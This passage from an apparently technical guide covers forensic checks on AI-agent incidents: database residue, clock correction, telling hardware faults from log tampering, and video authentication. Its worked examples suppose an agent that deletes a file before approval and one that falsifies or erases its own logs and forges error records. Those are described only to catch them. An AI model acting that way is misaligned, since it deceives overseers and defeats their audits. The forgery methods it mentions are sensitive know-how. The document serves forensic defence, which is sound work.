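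The researchers then overwrote that row with a new one. The deleted row's values survived in two indexes, which are sorted copies of a column that a database uses to speed up searches, and DBDetective could still show that no logged command explained the deletion. In another database, a deleted row survived two batches of ordinary activity, each with 10 deletions and 20 insertions, before the third overwrote it, and the indexes again preserved part of the row. Investigators who examine a database long after a deletion should therefore check the indexes as well as the table.

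DBDetective can also detect some unlogged reading. When the researchers read a large table from beginning to end in the PostgreSQL database, the table's last 32 pages (the blocks of data that a database reads at one time) remained in memory. This could help if investigators suspect that an agent copied customer data without changing it, although a backup program would also read the whole table.

The 2017 paper demonstrates the method on individual examples. *RADAR* (Nissan and Wagner, 2026) adapts it to newer kinds of database and tests detection on six of them.

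| How the database stores changes | Unlogged changes in each database | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps old versions for a time (four databases) | 10 deletions | Found all 10, and matched 21 logged deletions correctly |
| The same, after maintenance had removed old versions (two of the four) | 1 update, 1 insertion | Found both, but reported the update as an insertion |
| The same, after new data had overwritten old versions (the other two) | 10 updates | Found all 10, but reported them as insertions |
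| Overwrites records in place (two databases) | 1 update | Found it by comparing snapshots from before and after |

The tests run after the old versions were gone did not include a deletion, which would have left no record to flag. An investigator could look for such a deletion by listing the records that the log shows as added but never deleted, and checking whether they still exist. For a larger test with a million records in each of ten databases, Nissan and Wagner report processing times of 1 to 78 minutes but no detection rates.

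Innocent causes are common here too. Administrators sometimes switch off logging to save time when they load large amounts of data, which makes every row they load appear unexplained. The method also depends on who might have altered the storage. Editing database files directly is difficult because the database keeps checksums and several references to each row, and an inconsistent change can make it crash. But Nissan and Wagner assume an insider who does not control the operating system, so their results do not cover an agent that has gained administrator rights.

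### Records on other systems

*When the AI lies to its own logs* (2026) warns that an agent that can write to its own log may follow hidden instructions to omit or falsify entries. Traces elsewhere on the same machine may be no safer if the agent has administrator rights. In such cases, records on other systems matter most, for the reasons given in Zhao's proof.

| Record | What an investigator might check in the email case | Innocent reason for a mismatch |
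|---|---|---|
| Network | Whether the agent's machine connected to the mail gateway at 10:40 | One connection can carry several emails |
| Identity | Whether Alvarez was signed in, and from which computer | A session can stay open for days after one login |
| Billing | Whether the model provider charged for as many calls as the transcript contains | The harness repeated failed calls, or another program used the same account |
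| Recipient | Whether the email arrived at press@example.net, and when | A spam filter removed it |

Investigators can also compare the transcript with the provider's billing records, which are easy to overlook. If the provider charged for 130 calls in an hour and the transcript contains 118, the investigator must account for the other 12, and the provider may still have details of them.

### Correcting the clocks

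To compare times from two machines, investigators need to know each clock's offset, which is how far it was from the correct time. The rate at which the offset changes is the clock's drift. Checking the clock on the day of the seizure gives only that day's offset, so investigators look for older records that contain both the machine's own time and a time from an outside source. Vanini and colleagues call these time anchors. For example, when a browser saves a web page, it stores its own time and the server's time together. On another of their test machines, the browser dated a Google search 13:10:52, but the search address contained the time 16:05:55, so the clock was about 2 hours and 55 minutes slow.

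Suppose an agent deleted a customer file, which it was allowed to do only after a person approved the deletion. The authorisation server logged the approval at 14:20:10, and the agent's machine logged the deletion at 14:21:05, so the agent appears to have waited for approval.

The mail gateway has an accurate clock, so emails that the agent sent the same day can serve as time anchors. The agent's machine logged one email at 08:21:00 and the gateway received it at 08:19:31, which means that the agent's clock was 89 seconds fast. For an email that the agent logged at 20:21:00, the difference was 91 seconds. If the clock drifted steadily, its offset at time t was

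offset(t) = o₁ + (o₂ − o₁) × (t − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

where o₁ and o₂ are the offsets at the two anchor times t₁ and t₂. The deletion came halfway between the anchors, so the offset was 89 + 2 × 6/12 = 90 seconds. The investigator allows an error of 2 seconds either way for delivery delays and rounding, and 1 second for the authorisation server, whose clock was correct.

| | Approval | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
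| Logged time | 14:20:10 | 14:21:05 |
| Correction | None | −90 seconds |
| Corrected time | 14:20:10 | 14:19:35 |
| Possible range | 14:20:09 to 14:20:11 | 14:19:33 to 14:19:37 |

The corrected times reverse the order, showing that the agent deleted the file about 35 seconds before anyone approved it. According to Heinzl and Nissl, two times establish an order only if they differ by more than the sum of their possible errors. Here the possible errors add up to 3 seconds, so a 35-second difference is more than enough. If the corrected times had been 2 seconds apart, the investigator would have had to report the order as unknown.

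The calculation fails if somebody reset the clock between the two anchors. Vanini and colleagues put back a machine's clock and then created a file, which was given a creation time of 13:17:11. The clock was still correct at the nearest earlier anchor, so an investigator who relied on that anchor would have accepted the time. But event 4616 in the Windows security log recorded the clock's change from 17:01:26 to 13:07:31. Adding back the difference gives a true creation time of about 17:11. The Windows time service later corrected the clock, and its log entry shows the same difference to within a second. The service routinely makes smaller corrections, and a failing battery can cause a large clock error.

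Time anchors can be misleading. When Vanini and colleagues reopened a search page at 11:34, its address still contained the time of the original search, 10:44:59. An investigator who took that as the time of the later visit would conclude that a correct clock was 49 minutes fast. The outside clock may also be wrong. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74 percent were within 10 seconds of the correct time. The clocks of large web services are probably more accurate now, but using several anchors from different sources is still safer.

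The accuracy of a device's clock was disputed in a Connecticut murder trial. Richard Dabate said that an intruder had killed his wife Connie at about 9:05 a.m., but her Fitbit recorded movement until 10:05. The defence argued that the tracker took its time from another device, which could have been wrong. A prosecution expert thought an error of an hour very unlikely, and the jury convicted Dabate in 2022. Connie's iPhone also showed Facebook activity at around 9:40. But if the tracker took its time from that phone, both records depended on the same clock, and Facebook's server records would have been a better check.

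Once the clocks are corrected, investigators merge the records into a single timeline, normally in universal time (UTC) to avoid daylight-saving errors. Each entry should retain its original time, its source, the correction and the range of possible times, so that another examiner can repeat the calculation. Investigators also need to know whether each time records when the event happened or when the entry reached a central log server, because a network delay can make arrival times put two events in the wrong order. Automatic tools don't do all of this work. Plaso, a common program for building timelines, did not extract the timestamps from outside sources that Vanini and colleagues needed to check the clock.

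### How often examiners detect tampering

All these checks depend on people interpreting the results correctly. *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments* (Schneider, Düsel and colleagues, 2022) brings together seven experiments in which examiners had to say whether a disk or memory image was genuine or a forgery made by students. The table covers six of the experiments. In the seventh, students classified all six images correctly.

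| What the forgers did | Examiners | Forgeries detected | Genuine images recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added browser records | Students | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Added a network connection to a memory image | Students | 8 of 10 | 12 of 12 |
| Added a network connection to a memory image | Teams at a forensics conference | 75 of 91 | 84 of 92 |
| Removed browser records | Students | 20 of 31 | 12 of 12 |
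| Removed browser records, repeat with clearer instructions | Students | 19 of 21 | 18 of 21 |
| Removed browser records | Teams at a forensics conference | 34 of 54 | 30 of 47 |

The first experiment, reported in *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering* (Freiling and Hösch, 2018), found that detecting a forgery took less effort than making one. In two of the three later experiments, removed records were harder to detect than added ones, perhaps because a forger who adds a record has to make it agree with everything else on the machine.

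The last row is the most worrying, because the conference teams missed 20 of 54 forgeries and called 17 of 47 genuine images forged. They were only about 1.7 times as likely to call an image forged when it was forged as when it was genuine (63 percent against 36 percent). If an investigator initially put the chance of tampering at 10 percent, a "forged" verdict from such a team should raise it to only about 16 percent. For the added network connections, the same calculation gives about 51 percent.

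The teams had limited time, and an investigator on a real case would have more. One of the two best teams had prepared by recreating the image, so it knew what untouched records should look like. Investigators can do the same by running the same version of the harness on a clean machine, giving it a similar task, and restarting it or changing the machine's clock to see which irregularities appear without tampering.

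## Telling accidental corruption from deliberate alteration

When a hash check fails or part of a log becomes unreadable, investigators look for the cause by examining where the damage starts and stops, how the changed bytes differ from the originals, and whether the machine recorded a fault at about the same time. Hardware handles data in fixed-size units regardless of its meaning, so accidental damage tends to follow the edges of those units and to hit trivial and important entries alike. Someone who edits a log usually wants to change one particular fact without stopping the file from opening. Both patterns have exceptions, and some of these are very misleading.

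### Traces that faults leave

The smallest damage is a single flipped bit, where a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. A text file stores each ordinary character as eight bits, and the character 1 is 00110001. Flipping one of those bits can produce 0, 3, 5, 9, q, an exclamation mark or one of two characters that don't belong in plain text. It can't produce 8, which differs from 1 in two bits. So if a backup gives an email's attachment count as 1 and the current log gives it as 8, a single flipped bit can't explain the difference. According to *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post that quotes Google's and Facebook's papers on faulty processors, Google's engineers found text with flips recurring at one bit position, a pattern they thought unlikely to come from a programming error.

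Larger damage usually follows the boundaries of the disk's blocks, which are often 4,096 bytes long. The main study, *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008), examined 41 months of records from 1.53 million drives in NetApp storage systems. On drives with two to ten corrupt blocks, between 40 and 60 percent of those blocks typically had an adjacent corrupt block, which would almost never happen if the damage fell at random. One continuous run of damage is therefore normal for a failing disk, but disk failure would be a hard way to explain five separate damaged spots, each at a mention of the same customer.

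A lost write is harder to recognise. The drive reports that it has stored a block but never does, so the older version stays in place. If the block belongs to a database table, an approval given at 10:40 can revert to "pending". The old block is well formed and matches its own checksum, so it looks deliberately restored. Bairavasundaram and colleagues knew of real cases, and one drive model in their study had a related bug that lost recent data if the power went off.

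| Cause | Typical trace | Deliberate act that can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit | One character differs from the original by one bit | Changing a digit |
| Write cut off by power loss | An entry stops midway, often followed by zeros; the system logs a restart | Pulling the plug |
| Misdirected disk write | A whole block of unrelated data in the middle of the log | Overwriting the block |
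| Lost disk write | An older version of a block, with a valid checksum | Restoring an old copy |
| Worn flash cells | Read errors, or pages the drive cannot return | Damaging the drive |
| Faulty processor | Wrong values in well-formed entries, often from one machine | Falsifying the values |
| Software bug | The same error wherever some condition holds, on every machine with that version | Editing with a script |
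| Interrupted upload | A copy that matches the original up to a point and then ends | Cutting off the end |

Flash cells store data as electric charge, which leaks as the cells wear out. The drive corrects small errors and normally reports a failure when there are too many to correct. Worn flash therefore produces an unreadable page more often than a plausible wrong word.

### Faults that look selective

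At Facebook, now Meta, a hardware fault caused data loss that an investigator could easily have mistaken for deliberate deletion. A program was decompressing files and storing them in a database, but some files never arrived because one core of one processor made arithmetic errors. The core returned 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, although it computed 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly. Similar errors gave some files a size of zero, so the program treated them as empty and did not write them.

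The machine's event and kernel logs were clean. Anyone who examined only the database would have found certain files missing, the files around them intact, and no record of a fault. According to *Unreliability At Scale*, the engineers identified the machine only after they turned on logging for every step on all the machines doing the work. They then had to cut a 430,000-line program down to 60 lines to isolate the failing instructions.

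Accidents can also change the one fact in dispute. In a log that records each approval as 1 and each refusal as 0, a single flipped bit turns an approval into a refusal and leaves the file valid.

Deliberate alteration can also look like accidental damage. Someone who wants to remove ten minutes of a log can overwrite the whole block with zeros, or cut the power before the harness writes its buffered entries to disk. A deliberate power cut leaves the same traces on the disk as an accidental one, so investigators have to find out who had access to the server room or which account sent the shutdown command.

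### What error-detecting codes establish

Many file formats and storage systems add a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) to each record. The software treats the record as one long number, divides it by a fixed number and stores the remainder. A real CRC uses a form of binary arithmetic without carrying, but ordinary division shows the idea. For example, dividing the record 2304 by 97 leaves a remainder of 73. If a fault changes the record to 2804, the remainder becomes 88 and the check fails.

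The check misses an error only if the error changes the record by a multiple of 97. For example, it would miss a change from 2304 to 2401, because both leave a remainder of 73 when divided by 97. Changing one digit never changes the record by a multiple of 97, so the check catches every single-digit error. It misses about one in 97 large random errors. A 32-bit CRC has 2^32 possible values, so it misses only about one in 4.3 billion.

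Sheinwald (2002), in *iSCSI CRC Considerations*, gives the exact probability of an undetected error when each bit flips independently with probability ε:

P = Σ A_i ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i), summed from i = d to n

Here n is the combined length in bits of the record and its code, A_i is the number of valid combinations of record and code that contain exactly i ones, and d is the smallest number of bit flips that can turn one valid combination into another. The probability is zero when fewer than d bits flip. In records of up to about 11 kilobytes, d is 4 for the common CRC-32, so it always detects one, two or three flipped bits.

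If a log entry fails its CRC check, the entry or its stored CRC changed after the software computed the CRC. A disk fault can cause this, and so can a person who edits the raw bytes without knowing about the CRC. If an entry differs from the backup but passes the check, random disk damage is very unlikely. Editing is a strong candidate, because any program that saves the format properly computes a new CRC for whatever it saves. The investigator still has to rule out a lost write, which leaves an old entry in place with its old CRC, and a value that was already wrong when the software computed the CRC.

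A single wrong byte can make every later entry in a log fail its integrity check, even if those entries are intact. Koopman, Driscoll and Hall (2015), in *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, warn that an error in a record's length field makes software read the wrong bytes as the check code. If the software also uses that length to find the next entry, everything that follows may appear corrupt.

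Investigators should also repeat a failed check on a second computer, since a faulty processor can compute the wrong code or hash for an intact file. One of Google's processor cores encrypted data incorrectly but could decrypt its own output. Decrypting that data on any other machine produced gibberish, which an investigator could easily mistake for sabotage.

### Records of the fault itself

Computers keep several records of their own faults. Server memory usually has error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two, and the machine counts the repairs. Drives keep a health record that typically includes unreadable sectors, replaced sectors and sudden power losses. The operating system logs failed reads and writes, errors reported by the processor, and restarts after a crash.

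Records of drive errors are most useful when their time and address match the damage. A write error for the block where entries are missing is good evidence of a fault, but a total of 12 bad sectors somewhere on the drive is weak evidence. In the NetApp data, 19.5 percent of the cheaper "nearline" drives with silent corruption had also reported unreadable sectors, compared with 13.7 percent of all nearline drives. Drives that had reported unreadable sectors were thus only about 1.4 times as likely to have silent corruption as nearline drives overall. The absence of such reports is even weaker evidence against corruption, because about 80 percent of the corrupted drives had none.

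A clean error record is almost no evidence that a processor is working correctly. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 graphics processors (GPUs) that had silently computed wrong values at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Their error reports, status registers, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same as those of healthy devices, and their error-correcting code (ECC) counts were unrelated to the wrong values. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of defective devices. Detailed monitoring made the errors on two GPUs less frequent, so an investigator who adds logging to catch a fault may partly suppress it.

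Restarting a machine can also hide a fault. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance GPU that a diagnostic tool had flagged for faulty memory. The GPU passed every test right after a restart, but the same fault returned a month later. Investigators should save the error counts before anyone restarts the machine, and shouldn't treat one clean test afterwards as proof that the hardware was sound.

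### How often hardware corrupts data silently

A 2007 test at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, wrote about 97 petabytes across 3,000 machines over six months. According to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), 128 megabytes were permanently corrupted, or about one byte in 760 million. The errors occurred on only 100 of the machines.

Corruption was also unevenly distributed in the NetApp data. Checksums detected silent corruption on 0.86 percent of nearline drives and 0.065 percent of the more expensive "enterprise" drives. One percent of the affected drives accounted for more than half of the roughly 400,000 corrupt blocks. An investigator who finds one corrupt block in a log should therefore check the rest of the drive, since corruption in unrelated files would make an accidental fault more likely than deliberate alteration.

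In *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021), Google described processor cores that compute wrong results without warning, and put their number at a few per several thousand machines. Facebook had found hundreds of faulty processors by 2021. SIGARCH, the professional society for computer architecture, puts the rate in large fleets at around one device in a thousand. That is about ten times the limit manufacturers aim for in commercial chips, which is 100 defective parts per million.

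The newest fleet data come from the two ByteDance studies, published in July 2026. Lei and colleagues ran a detector during the training of large language models and found 18 incidents of silent corruption, on 13 faulty GPUs, in 35 million GPU-hours. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about a 1 in 10,000 chance per day for a server with eight GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. The true rate of corruption may be higher, because the detector checked only some of the calculations and the GPUs had passed a strict test before use.

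Testing before the GPUs entered service found only a quarter of the defects that Zheng and colleagues studied, and 40 percent appeared after about a year. A test certificate from installation is therefore little help to an investigator a year later.

A faulty GPU, unlike a faulty disk, changes what the model computes, so the harness may accurately record a sentence that the same model would not have produced on sound hardware. All these figures come from data centres. A computer in a car has to withstand heat, vibration and sudden power loss, so its error rates could be considerably higher.

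### Weighing a fault against tampering

Investigators can combine several pieces of evidence with Bayes' rule, which in this case takes the form

odds of tampering after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if somebody tampered with the log, divided by its probability if a fault caused the damage. A ratio above 1 favours tampering.

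Suppose an agent's log fills 200 disk blocks and one of them contains only zeros. The zeroed block covers the minute when the operator says a person approved a disputed email. No backup exists. The operating system logged a disk error for that block on the same day. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Evidence | Probability if a fault | Probability if tampering | Likelihood ratio |
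|---|---|---|---|
| The damage fills exactly one block | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1/18 |
| The block is the one with the disputed approval | 0.005 | 0.90 | 180 |
| The system logged a disk error for that block | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1/40 |

The 0.005 is 1 in 200, because a fault could have hit any of the 200 blocks. The first two rows together give a ratio of 180/18 = 10, which favours tampering. Including the disk error divides that by 40, giving 1/4, which favours a fault. The conclusion also depends on how likely tampering seemed beforehand, given who had access and something to gain.

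| Probability of tampering beforehand | After the first two rows | After all three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 53% | 3% |
| 50% | 91% | 20% |
| 90% | 99% | 69% |

Two investigators who agree on all the evidence could therefore report 3 percent and 69 percent. Forensic experts often avoid this problem by reporting only the likelihood ratio and leaving the starting probability to the court.

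The 180 in the second row is the easiest figure to get wrong. It is correct only if the investigator knew which entry mattered before finding the damage. If 20 of the 200 blocks contain something somebody might have wanted to hide, and damage to any of them would have seemed equally suspicious, the probability that a fault would damage one of them is 20/200, or 0.1. The ratio then falls from 180 to 9, and the first two rows together slightly favour a fault.

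Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. An agent with administrator rights could have erased the block and then added a false disk error to the same machine's system log. In that case the third row deserves much less weight, unless the system had already sent the error to a log server the agent could not reach.

The probability that a corrupt drive was tampered with depends on how rare tampering is, as well as how rare accidental faults are. About 0.5 percent of the nearline drives in the NetApp study developed silent corruption in a year. Concluding from this that a corrupt drive has a 99.5 percent chance of having been tampered with is a common kind of mistake, because it ignores that tampering may be even rarer.

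### False alarms from a changed log format

A hash chain can fail verification even when every entry is unchanged. The documentation of *waxseal*, an open-source logging library for AI agents, describes a production system whose developers added fields to the data covered by the hashes without giving the new format its own version label. The checking software applied the new rule to the old entries, and they all failed.

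The earlier toy hash chain can reproduce the mistake. It produced the hashes 53, 79, 55 and 90 from the number of files attached to each of four emails. Suppose a software update also adds the number of recipients, which was one for each email. The new software then calculates 54, 80, 56 and 91, which don't match the recorded hashes, so it rejects all four entries.

Verification failures caused by a format change in a software update are usually easy to identify. Every entry from before the update fails, every later one passes, and the boundary matches the date the new version went into use. If the investigator preserved the old version, checking the old entries with it will show whether the format change caused the failures. If some old entries still fail, the format change does not explain them.

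The *waxseal* library labels each entry with a fingerprint of its format. It reports entries in formats it doesn't recognise as "unverifiable" and reserves "broken" for entries that fail a check it can perform. This is more sensible than Sharif's rule that any mismatch counts as tampering. However, going by the documented order of checks, a forger who alters an entry and gives it an unknown format label would probably get it reported as "unverifiable" rather than "broken". Investigators should therefore follow up on any "unverifiable" entry by looking for the software that wrote it.

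A format change can also make intact data look lost. In August 2026, a release of the agent-memory tool beads accidentally included a change to its database layout. Users who went back to the earlier program could not open their databases, which were at version 65, because that program supported only versions up to 53.

### When the cause cannot be determined

Sometimes the evidence fits a fault and tampering about equally well. This is likely when no older copy exists, the error records do not cover the period, and somebody has replaced or discarded the hardware. Bairavasundaram and colleagues had detailed records from the manufacturer's own systems, but they write that in many cases nobody could identify the source of the corruption. At ByteDance, one apparent hardware fault turned out to be a bug in the training software, which had written data outside its proper area of memory.

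Investigators can test their conclusion by varying the uncertain probabilities within reasonable limits. If the likelihood ratio stays well above or well below 1, they can report which explanation the evidence supports. If it crosses 1, as it did when the number of suspicious blocks rose from 1 to 20, they should report that the cause is undetermined.

The report should still state what the investigator established, for example: "One block of the log, covering 10:40 to 10:41 on 6 March, contains only zeros. The system recorded a disk error for this block on the same day, but the machine's administrators could have created both the damage and the error record. The evidence does not establish whether a fault or a person caused the loss. The drive's internal error log, which the manufacturer can read, might settle the question."

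## Authenticating surveillance video

In the email case, a camera in Alvarez's office might show who was at the laptop at 10:40, when the transcript records a person's approval. Before relying on the footage, an examiner has to establish that it came from that camera, covers the period without gaps and contains only what the camera recorded. Most surveillance video has no signature, so examiners look for traces that cameras, recorders and editing programs leave in the file and the picture.

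SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* calls for using every applicable test because no single test is reliable enough. To limit bias, it also advises giving the examiner only the case information needed for the work.

### File structure and metadata

The examiner starts by making test recordings on the same recorder, or on one of the same model with the same software, and exporting them in every way the recorder allows. A video file contains compressed pictures, an index and sometimes sound. Common formats let manufacturers arrange these parts in different orders and add their own, so files from one model tend to share a layout that editing software doesn't reproduce. This invented comparison shows what an examiner might find.

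| Feature | Test recording | Questioned file |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the main parts | Video data, then index | Index, then video data |
| Manufacturer's own data block | Present | Absent |
| Software field | Empty | Name of a conversion program |
| Interval between complete frames | 50 frames | 250 frames |

(Video formats store a complete frame only now and then, and record the changes in between.)

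These differences show that another program wrote the questioned file, but not that anyone altered the pictures. A police officer may have converted the clip so that it would play on an ordinary computer. The examiner should ask for the recorder itself, or a forensic image of it, and compare the converted clip with the original.

Many recorders use a proprietary format that only the manufacturer's software can write. SWGDE considers it almost impossible to edit such a file and save it in the same format. This is true only as long as nobody outside the company has software that can do it. Someone could edit a clip in an open format such as MP4 and put it back on the recorder before investigators collect the footage.

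Anyone can change a file's metadata, such as its recording date or camera model, without affecting playback, so metadata that matches the claimed camera is weak evidence of authenticity. SWGDE recommends reading metadata with more than one program, because programs can interpret the same field differently.

### Timestamps, frame counts and the recorder's log

Suppose the clip from Alvarez's office runs from 10:30:00 to 10:50:00 by its on-screen clock, and the camera records 25 frames a second. The file should contain 20 × 60 × 25 = 30,000 frames. If it has only 29,250, then 750 frames, or 30 seconds of video, are missing. A jump in the on-screen clock from 10:39:45 to 10:40:15 would show that the missing frames were consecutive.

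The recorder's event log may explain the gap. Many recorders save video only when something moves, so the log might show that recording stopped at 10:39:45 and resumed 30 seconds later. If the log shows continuous recording, the examiner looks for exports, deletions, clock changes and logins around that time, and for disk damage. An overloaded recorder also drops frames, but usually a few at a time throughout the file.

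Counting frames doesn't reveal footage that has been replaced with a clip of the same length. *Detecting Malicious False Frame Injection Attacks on Surveillance Systems at the Edge* describes intruders who take over a camera and insert earlier footage of an ordinary scene to hide what is happening. Examiners can search for such copies by comparing frames. Random noise makes every frame slightly different, even in an empty room, so a long run of frames that closely matches an earlier run suggests copying. A short run may only mean that the recorder repeated a frame to fill a gap.

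### Sensor noise

Manufacturing differences make some pixels on an image sensor slightly more sensitive to light than others. The resulting pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), is stable over the sensor's life and can serve as a fingerprint of the camera. Altinisik, Tasdemir and Sencar (2019), in *Mitigation of H.264 and H.265 Video Compression for Reliable PRNU Estimation*, use the standard model:

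I = I₀ + I₀K + θ

Here I is the recorded image, I₀ is the light that reached the sensor, K is the pattern and θ is all other noise. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so a pixel with K = 0.02 records 2 percent too much light.

To estimate K, the examiner records reference images with the camera, preferably of a plain, evenly lit surface. A filter removes the noise from each image, and subtracting the filtered image from the original leaves the noise, W. The estimate for each pixel is

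K = Σ I_i W_i / Σ I_i², summed over all the reference images

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100, 200 and 50 in three images, with noise of 3, 3 and 2. Then K is (300 + 600 + 100) / (10,000 + 40,000 + 2,500), or about 0.019. Averaging over many images reduces the random noise but keeps the sensor's pattern.

To test a questioned frame, the examiner extracts its noise and measures how well it correlates with the pattern the camera should have left, which is the frame's brightness multiplied by K. Software then shifts one pattern against the other and repeats the measurement at every other alignment. The score, called peak-to-correlation energy (PCE), is

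PCE = c(0)² / average of c(s)² over the other shifts s

where c(s) is the correlation at shift s. If the correlation at the correct alignment is 12 times its typical size elsewhere, the score is 144. Examiners often treat a score above 60 as a match, following *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification*, which used more than a million photographs from 6,896 cameras.

Videos are harder to match to their source cameras than photographs. In *Performance Evaluation of Source Camera Attribution by Using Likelihood Ratio Methods*, Ferrara, Haraksim and Beslay (2021) measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The ranges for this rate cover three ways of combining the frames.

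| Questioned video | Reference recordings | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not stabilised | Video | 0.08% to 1.98% |
| Not stabilised | Photographs and video | 16.5% to 23.9% |
| Stabilised | Video | 26.5% to 30.9% |
| Stabilised | Photographs and video | 22.7% to 33.5% |

For footage from a fixed camera without stabilisation, the examiner should therefore make the reference recordings as video on the same camera.

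Digital stabilisation shifts, crops and warps each frame to remove camera shake, so the sensor's pattern no longer lines up from one frame to the next. Altinisik and Sencar (2019), in *Source Camera Verification for Strongly Stabilized Videos*, searched for the warps and reversed them block by block. They verified the source of only 23 to 30 percent of strongly stabilised videos, but made no false attributions. With such footage, a match can be good evidence that a particular camera recorded the video, but a failure to match is almost no evidence that it didn't. This limitation matters more for phones and body-worn cameras than for wall-mounted cameras.

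Compression discards fine detail, including much of the sensor pattern. Altinisik and colleagues compressed videos from 25 phones at each level of the common H.264 format, from 1 (lightest) to 51 (heaviest), and found that the pattern disappeared above about level 28. A video can still look good after losing much of the pattern. At level 21, the visible error was about the same as in a JPEG photograph of quality 89, which is high, but the pattern was as weak as in one of quality 66.

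Researchers improved a method of identifying a video's source camera by switching off a smoothing filter in the video decoder and giving lightly compressed areas more weight. In four-second clips compressed to a low data rate, 17 of 28 videos scored below 60 with the standard method, compared with five with the improved one. More footage also helps. *Compression effects and scene details on the source camera identification* (2024) describes earlier work that needed a ten-minute clip to identify the source of video at 264 × 352 pixels, a resolution that older surveillance systems often use.

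Modern phones cause false matches because their image processing adds patterns that all phones of a model share. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) traced false matches to such patterns in several Galaxy models. Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026), in *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, tested photographs from 30 recent phones. To keep false matches between phones of the same model and software version to 5 percent, they had to raise the match threshold from the usual 60 to between 213 and 2,652. An examiner who applies the usual threshold to a new phone could easily accuse the wrong owner. At the higher thresholds, the test found only 11 to 53 percent of true matches. Subtracting the average score for the other phones in the group raised this to between 44 and 94 percent, but the method assumes that the true source is among the candidates, so it isn't ready for casework.

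A forger can also copy a camera's pattern into another picture. Geradts (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, estimated the pattern from ten images and added it to images from a different camera. All 100 forgeries scored about 60 without visible changes. A second test checks whether the forgery is unusually closely related to the images the forger used. It caught every forgery at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent images, but a conventional statistical cut-off wrongly flagged 13 percent. Geradts used simulated sensors, so these rates may not hold for real cameras. The examiner also needs the images the forger is likely to have collected, which are easier to find when the copied camera belongs to someone who posts photographs online than when it is an office camera whose footage has leaked.

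### Mains hum

Mains electricity alternates at about 50 hertz (cycles per second) in most of Europe and Asia and 60 in the United States. The exact frequency changes constantly with supply and demand, and *A Study on Smart Online Frame Forging Attacks against Video Surveillance System* (2019) explains that these changes are nearly the same throughout a power grid. Microphones record the frequency as a faint hum from nearby equipment, and cameras can record it as flicker in electric light.

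To date a recording, the examiner filters the sound to isolate frequencies near 50 or 60 hertz, splits it into short windows and estimates the frequency in each. For example, four ten-second windows might differ from 50 hertz by −20, 10, 20 and −10 thousandths of a hertz. Software then compares the sequence of estimates with a database of the grid's past frequency to find the period that fits best.

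| Possible start | Grid's differences from 50 hertz, in thousandths | Sum of squared differences from the clip |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39:50 | 5, −18, 11, 22 | 2,514 |
| 10:40:00 | −18, 11, 22, −9 | 10 |
| 10:40:10 | 11, 22, −9, 3 | 2,115 |

The clip fits a start time of 10:40:00 far better than the alternatives. Real comparisons need several minutes of sound because short patterns recur by chance.

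The hum can also reveal cuts. It is a regular wave, so removing part of the recording usually joins two points that don't line up. The resulting jump in phase, the wave's position in its cycle, is

jump = 360° × f × d, minus any whole turns

where f is the frequency and d is the length of the removed part in seconds. Removing 3.007 seconds at 50 hertz takes out 150.35 cycles and leaves a jump of 0.35 × 360 = 126 degrees. Removing exactly 3 seconds takes out 150 whole cycles and leaves no jump. If the examiner can detect only jumps of more than 10 degrees, about one random cut in 18 will escape. A long cut may still show up in the database comparison, because the sound before and after it will match the grid at times too far apart.

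Dating silent footage by the flicker of its lighting is harder. Lamps on a 50-hertz supply flicker 100 times a second, so a camera taking 25 frames a second captures every fourth flicker at the same point in its cycle, and the light appears steady. But most cameras read the sensor row by row, so the rows of a single frame record different moments of the flicker, and software can use them to recover the frequency.

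*Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (2026) found that software used to identify the type of electrical grid from the flicker in a single clip gives an answer that depends on the camera's frame rate rather than the mains supply. The software returned wrong answers with high confidence instead of returning no result. Examiners should therefore report the frame rate with any such result, and give no result at frame rates where the method fails.

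Results are better with a grid database for comparison. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (2026) reports that its method accepted 93 percent of genuine audio recordings and all genuine videos in a test on real recordings. When checking claimed recording times, the method reached an AUC of 1.0, which means it separated true cases from false ones perfectly in that test. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

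Many surveillance cameras have no microphone, and a room lit by daylight has no flicker. A skilled forger could also filter out the original hum and add one that fits the claimed time.

### Double compression

Editing a compressed video normally means decoding it, changing the frames and compressing them again. The second compression leaves traces because both compressions round numbers that describe the picture. Suppose the camera rounds these numbers to multiples of 5 and the editing program then rounds them to multiples of 3:

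```
after the first compression    0   5  10  15  20  25  30
after the second compression   0   6   9  15  21  24  30
```

The values 3, 12, 18 and 27 are also multiples of 3, so a video compressed only once with steps of 3 would contain them, but here they never appear. An examiner who counts how often each value occurs can therefore see gaps left by the earlier compression. There are no such gaps if both compressions use the same steps. Nam, Ahn and Kwon (2021), in *DHNet*, gave counts of this kind to a neural network designed to detect double compression in MPEG-4 video, a format that many surveillance systems use.

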